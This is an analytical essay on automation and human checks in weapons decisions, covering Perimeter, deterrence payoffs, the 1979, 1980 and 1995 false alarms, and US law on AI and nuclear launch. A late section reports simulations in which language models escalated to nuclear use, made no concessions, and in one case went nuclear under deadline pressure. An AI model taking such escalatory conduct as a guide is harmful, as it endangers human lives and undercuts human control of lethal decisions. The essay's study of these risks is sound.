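People get little practice at refusing a machine that is almost always right. If the software is wrong about one alert in 1,000 and a crew handles 20 alerts a day, the crew will see a real error about once every 50 days. If instructors add one false alert a day, the crew will practise on about 50 planted errors for each real one.

Commanders could also use the results to learn how good the check is. If a crew caught 80 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, at least for errors of that kind. Armies could test two-person crews and individuals in the same way and compare them. Measured error rates could then replace some of the invented ones in the argument about a second decision-maker.

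There is less evidence that the practice itself makes people better checkers. In one study that ISMP cites, pharmacists caught 95% of planted errors regardless of workload, but the purpose was to measure their performance, not to train them. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid's wrong instructions were more common followed fewer of them. That could mean suspicion makes people check, or that people who check notice more faults.

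Planting errors is risky. Hawaii's false alert began with an unannounced drill, and Taiwan's missile hit a fishing boat after a sailor practised on a live system. Instructors would therefore have to use a simulator or physically disconnect the weapon. A crew that sees too many fake alerts may also learn to doubt real ones, so its trainers should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

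### Nurses, students and weapon crews

The medical results apply best to jobs that, like a nurse's check, involve matching one record against another. Two officers do this when they compare a launch order with an authentication card, and airmen do it when they check a missile's payload against a list. Either person can find the error by looking, and they often have time to do so. The check at Minot should have been easier than most of the nurses' checks because the payload was visible through a window.

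The results are a poorer guide to identifying aircraft or choosing targets, where the screen may not show the information needed to catch an error. An enemy may also build a decoy to fool every operator who sees it, whereas medicine labels aren't designed to mislead nurses. Because the same missing information or decoy can mislead both operators, a second operator is likely to help less than a second nurse.

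Experiments also contain far more errors than ordinary work. The 2026 trial had more than one opportunity to catch an error for every two doses, and the students' aid failed on 12 of 100 events. People who often find errors have a reason to keep looking, but a missile officer may serve for years without seeing a false launch order. These trials may therefore overstate how often weapon crews would catch errors.

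Military training and the stakes could push the rates the other way. A missile officer is screened and regularly tested, and knows what a mistake would do, while a student in a simulator may be bored. But experts make these errors too. Professional pilots followed faulty automation in experiments, and radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software suggested a wrong answer. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained soldiers, although the Army's board thought their training inadequate.

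Most of the medical trials also count the wrong doses that nurses stopped but rarely count the right doses that they held up. Hospitals have less reason to worry about a mistaken refusal, because a patient can usually wait ten minutes while two nurses settle a disagreement. On a ship under attack, a mistaken refusal could let a missile through. A navy can therefore learn more from these trials about how many false releases a second person might prevent than about how many necessary releases that person might block or delay.

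## Automatic nuclear retaliation and false alarms

Of all missed releases, nuclear planners most fear a failure to strike back after a nuclear attack. The attack might kill everyone with the authority to respond, or the survivors might see no point in killing millions more people. A machine that retaliated by itself would solve both problems, but it could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

### Why an enemy may doubt the threat

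Strategists often describe the survivors' choice as the second move in a two-move game. An attacker decides whether to launch a surprise attack, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 10 | −100 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −101 |

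The defender loses one more point if it retaliates, perhaps because the attacker would fire its remaining missiles in reply. After an attack, the defender therefore does better by not retaliating. An attacker who works this out expects to gain 10 points, so it attacks. The defender can promise beforehand to retaliate, but the promise doesn't change what it will want to do after an attack. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A machine that must retaliate takes this choice away from the defender. The attacker then gets −100 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't attack.

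Retaliation can deter even when it is uncertain. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at *q*, an attack has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 9%. Survivors might well retaliate out of anger or duty, and military crews nearly always obey orders. On these numbers, an arsenal under human control would deter most attacks, and an automatic system would add little deterrence.

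Automatic retaliation could add more to deterrence in a crisis. If the attacker fears that the other side is about to strike first, waiting may be worth −50 instead of 0, and only a probability of retaliation above about 55% would deter an attack. Doubts about retaliation also grow when a country promises to avenge an ally. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk losing New York to defend Paris.

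### Schelling, Kahn and the doomsday machine

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes gain by giving up a choice. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

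Schelling also described threats that work by raising a risk. If a rope ties two climbers together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. A country can do something similar by putting its missiles on high alert or giving junior officers authority to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that somebody must still choose to fire under those policies, while an automated system leaves less room for choice. But people still have to design the system and turn it on, and they may be able to turn it off.

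Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His hypothetical doomsday machine was a computer connected to bombs powerful enough to kill everyone on Earth, and it would detonate them if the Soviet Union committed any of a list of forbidden acts. Kahn thought such a machine could be frightening, reliable and fairly cheap. He rejected it because nobody could control what followed if deterrence failed even once.

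The machine deters only an enemy who knows about it. An attacker who doesn't know expects no retaliation and attacks. The machine then fires, and both countries get the worst result in the table. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers. The machine therefore doesn't deter the attack, and it destroys the world.

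Announcing an automatic retaliation system may not be enough to deter an enemy, because a country could claim to have a machine that it never built. The country couldn't easily prove its claim by letting the enemy inspect the software, since the enemy might learn how to disable the machine. If the enemy suspects a hidden off switch, it will again doubt that the country would retaliate. The enemy also has to be confident that the machine won't fire by mistake. Otherwise, the enemy may be afraid to hold off attacking, which makes it harder to deter.

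Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was warning NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. After a vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Participants who read that a computer would automatically launch the weapon rated the probability of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Vladimir Putin would decide. In the computer group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% in the Putin group.

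The advantage was less consistent in two further experiments with milder wording, one of them on 117 members of Parliament. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which would be difficult to establish in practice. Russia in the scenario was protecting an invasion rather than deterring a nuclear attack, so if automation does make threats more credible, it could help an aggressor too.

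### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders wanted central control and rejected predelegation, but they feared an attack that would kill them before they could give an order. They dug deep bunkers and built a system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. It went on duty in 1985. Accounts differ on the details, but pieced together they give this sequence:

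1. The leadership turns the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors search for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, adds that if the link works and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down.
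4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to a crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which can then launch even if their own crews are dead.

Popular accounts of the system often leave out its crew. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the article that made the system public, said that it let thousands of warheads launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. Blair described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first was apparently a command missile, and the second received its launch order from the first. The test showed that the radio link worked, but not whether a person started the sequence.

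Most later accounts of the Soviet Dead Hand include human operators. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of a 2009 Wired article mentions a single man with a launch button. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" in an article about Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel assigned to perfect it. However, *the dead hand* (2009), an online article, reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raised the possibility of a fully automatic system. Some of those officials questioned whether the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it. A human crew seems more likely, because the accounts that draw on Yarynich and other insiders describe one, but outsiders can't verify this.

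Perimeter is a compromise between machine release and predelegation because it has a crew. Under Eisenhower's instructions, an American commander had to judge whether an attack was under way and whether the president was out of reach. Perimeter used sensors and communications checks to determine both, and the officers had only to act on the results.

How much protection the officers gave against false alarms is uncertain. They would have been deep underground with dead telephone lines and little evidence beyond the machine's readings, and three people who rely on the same readings are likely to make the same mistake. They could still have refused to launch because they saw no point in revenge. That possibility brings back the commitment problem, though an enemy would have been unwise to count on a refusal.

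Perimeter stayed secret until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it could do little to deter an enemy who didn't know of it. WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes an explanation from Wired by two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and his colleague Zheleznyakov, who said the system's purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". In their account, a leader who saw a doubtful warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died.

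On that account, automatic retaliation could have reduced the danger from false alarms even if the Americans didn't know about it. But Blair reports that the Soviet Union also adopted launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. So Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, but they could still fire early. Perimeter may still exist. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and working.

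### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave a president with six minutes at most.

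Under one American proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct it. This would give a machine more authority than Perimeter has by most accounts. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight.

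Lowther and McGiffin described three other ways out and found drawbacks in each:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example with missiles on trucks and trains. It would then have to absorb the attack before it responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could place missiles close to its adversaries so that they too had only minutes, in the hope of pushing them towards arms control.

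They were less committed to their fourth option than the headlines suggested. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button, but they had also written that AI "is no panacea" and that a system can't learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, as a computer learned the board game Go. They added that choosing this option was not their main concern. They returned to the subject five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats.

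O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". One reason for agreeing with him is that the United States doesn't need to fire within minutes. The pressure to fire quickly comes from the land-based missiles, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* points out that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines, which are nearly invulnerable at sea and could retaliate hours or days later.

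Submarines protect against losing the weapons better than they protect against losing the leaders. American submarine crews can't launch without a code from outside, so someone must survive to send it. An automatic system is one way to address this problem, but presidential successors and airborne command posts are alternatives that keep a person in charge.

Schwartz and Horowitz also object that engineers have almost no real data on nuclear attacks with which to train a system, and that the data they choose may reflect their own fears. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that fitted their suspicions, and its results contributed to a war scare in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of hackers as well. In war games they cite, some teams could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command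 computers. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test program that simulated an attack got into the live American missile warning system. Screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, and at other command centres showed a huge Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

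Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between headquarters. NORAD's sensors showed nothing, and officers called off the alert after a few minutes. The false alarm recurred three days later. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused both. The communications equipment constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

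The alarm of 25 January 1995 came from a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one that would explode high up and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that would have let him authorise a launch. Within several minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea about 24 minutes after take-off. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to ordering a strike.

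Whether a machine would have fired depends on its rule. The table compares three simple ones.

| Alarm | Fire when command screens show a large attack | Fire when a sensor reports any possible incoming missile | Fire after nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes | No | No |
| June 1980 | Probably | No | No |
| January 1995 | No | Possibly, in the first minutes | No |

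A rule that combined the first two conditions would have got all three right. But it might still have failed if a satellite had mistakenly reported hundreds of missiles, since Petrov's alarm came from a faulty sensor reading and not from the display. The last rule, which resembles Perimeter's, is by far the safest against false warnings because it does not depend on warnings. It could fail in other ways, for example if a terrorist bomb or an accident with a nuclear weapon in the capital caused both an explosion and silence.

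The officers in 1979 and 1980 found the errors by checking separate information. Designers could program a machine to make the same comparison, and after these alarms they surely would, but a comparison for a fault that nobody has seen yet is harder to program.

The officers also needed time, and in 1979 the check took about six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that a president would have roughly 10 minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, but Lowther and McGiffin expect only about six. If they are right, people could no longer rely on checks as slow as the one in 1979, whether or not a machine made the final decision.

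### How small the risk of error has to be

Suppose a country faces a 0.2% chance of a deliberate nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation would cut it to 0.1%. Let *f* be the yearly chance that the system fires on a false alarm. With automation, the total yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% + *f*, so automation makes war more likely if *f* exceeds 0.1%. If the system also removes some risk that people would fire by mistake, this threshold rises by that amount.

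If serious false alarms come once every ten years, the machine's chance of a mistaken launch stays below 0.1% a year only if it fires on fewer than one in 100 of them. Confirming this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 300 such alarms in a row without a launch (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), or about 3,000 years. Engineers could simulate alarms much faster, but only the kinds they had thought of, and the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 each had a different cause.

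The number of wars is also a poor measure of the harm. Suppose an attack kills 50 million people and retaliation kills another 50 million. If nobody would retaliate under human control, as supporters of the machine fear, the expected number of deaths is 0.2% of 50 million, or 100,000 a year. With the machine, attacks are half as likely but each leads to 100 million deaths, so the expected number is still 100,000 a year. In this example, even a machine that never made a mistake would save no lives overall, and any risk of a false launch would increase expected deaths.

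The defender's own expected losses would fall from 100,000 to 50,000, so a government that counts only its own citizens might still want the machine. These results depend on the invented probabilities. If automation cut the chance of attack by 90% instead of half, it could save many lives on both sides. But it could have that effect only if enemies seriously doubted that people would retaliate, and there is little sign of such doubt.

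### Crisis simulations with AI models

Two studies from 2026 examined how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, though nobody has published a test of an automatic retaliation system. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

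In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained in most games and lost every game to the other models. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games.

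But the rules encouraged escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and won the game by gaining enough. A model that made concessions would usually have lost, so the models may have made none simply because that was how to win. The games also had no human players for comparison. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Payne attributes two of these to an accident rule, under which a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a wider campaign of limited strikes, respectively. In some footnotes, Payne writes that it chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text. The accident rule is the part of the study most relevant to false release. Only the side that had the accident knew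 about it, so the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack, as the target of a machine's mistaken launch would.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy, written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models recommended using or threatening to use them 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States.

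The number of decisions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). Payne's scoring rules and the momentum of a crisis could plausibly explain the rest. A low rate per decision is therefore not very reassuring if a system makes many decisions.

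Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options, so a weapon designer could make a model more consistent. Still, it would be hard to base a threat of certain retaliation on a system whose answers vary between runs.

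These studies can show how particular models tend to behave and how much a deadline or the country they advise affects that behavior, but not what a president would do with the advice. Newer models may also behave differently. Both teams worry less about a language model launching missiles than about one shaping the options that leaders see.

### What the rules forbid

American law on AI and nuclear weapons is fairly weak so far. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the government carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, confirms that Congress enacted it. The section also covers nuclear safeguards and the checking of messages from commanders, as Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's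 NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* explains. But its title calls it a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion, and it sets no penalty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further and would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is included in the final act.

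In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that section 1638 reflected the same policy. The statement matters because the two countries agree on little else about nuclear weapons, but it isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because the same missile could be switched from human to computer launch control within a day.

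The wording of these rules also affects whether they would prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, under which the president would choose the responses before any attack. A supporter could use the envelope argument to claim that a human had therefore made the decision, which might satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. The proposal would fit badly with section 1638, which calls for human action when the order is carried out. The Senate draft would probably rule it out because the computer would decide when to launch.

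None of these rules keeps AI out of the earlier steps. Encode, an advocacy group that helped shape section 1638, says in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. There are good reasons to allow it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that more autonomous systems, used properly, could reduce the risk of accidents and give leaders more time. Software that compared data from every sensor within seconds might have ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 before any bomber crew started its engines.

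A president with 10 minutes to decide may accept the software's report without question. Suppose better software halves the number of false alarms that reach the president, but its good record makes the president three times as likely to believe each one. The risk of a mistaken launch then rises by half, even though a human still gives every order.

The committee's draft also leaves out a ban on using AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a June 2026 bill. A president could therefore choose among strike plans that software had drawn up, with little time to ask why they included one city and not another.

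According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Perimeter still works and has a crew in its bunker, Russia could keep the system and still claim to honor its promise.
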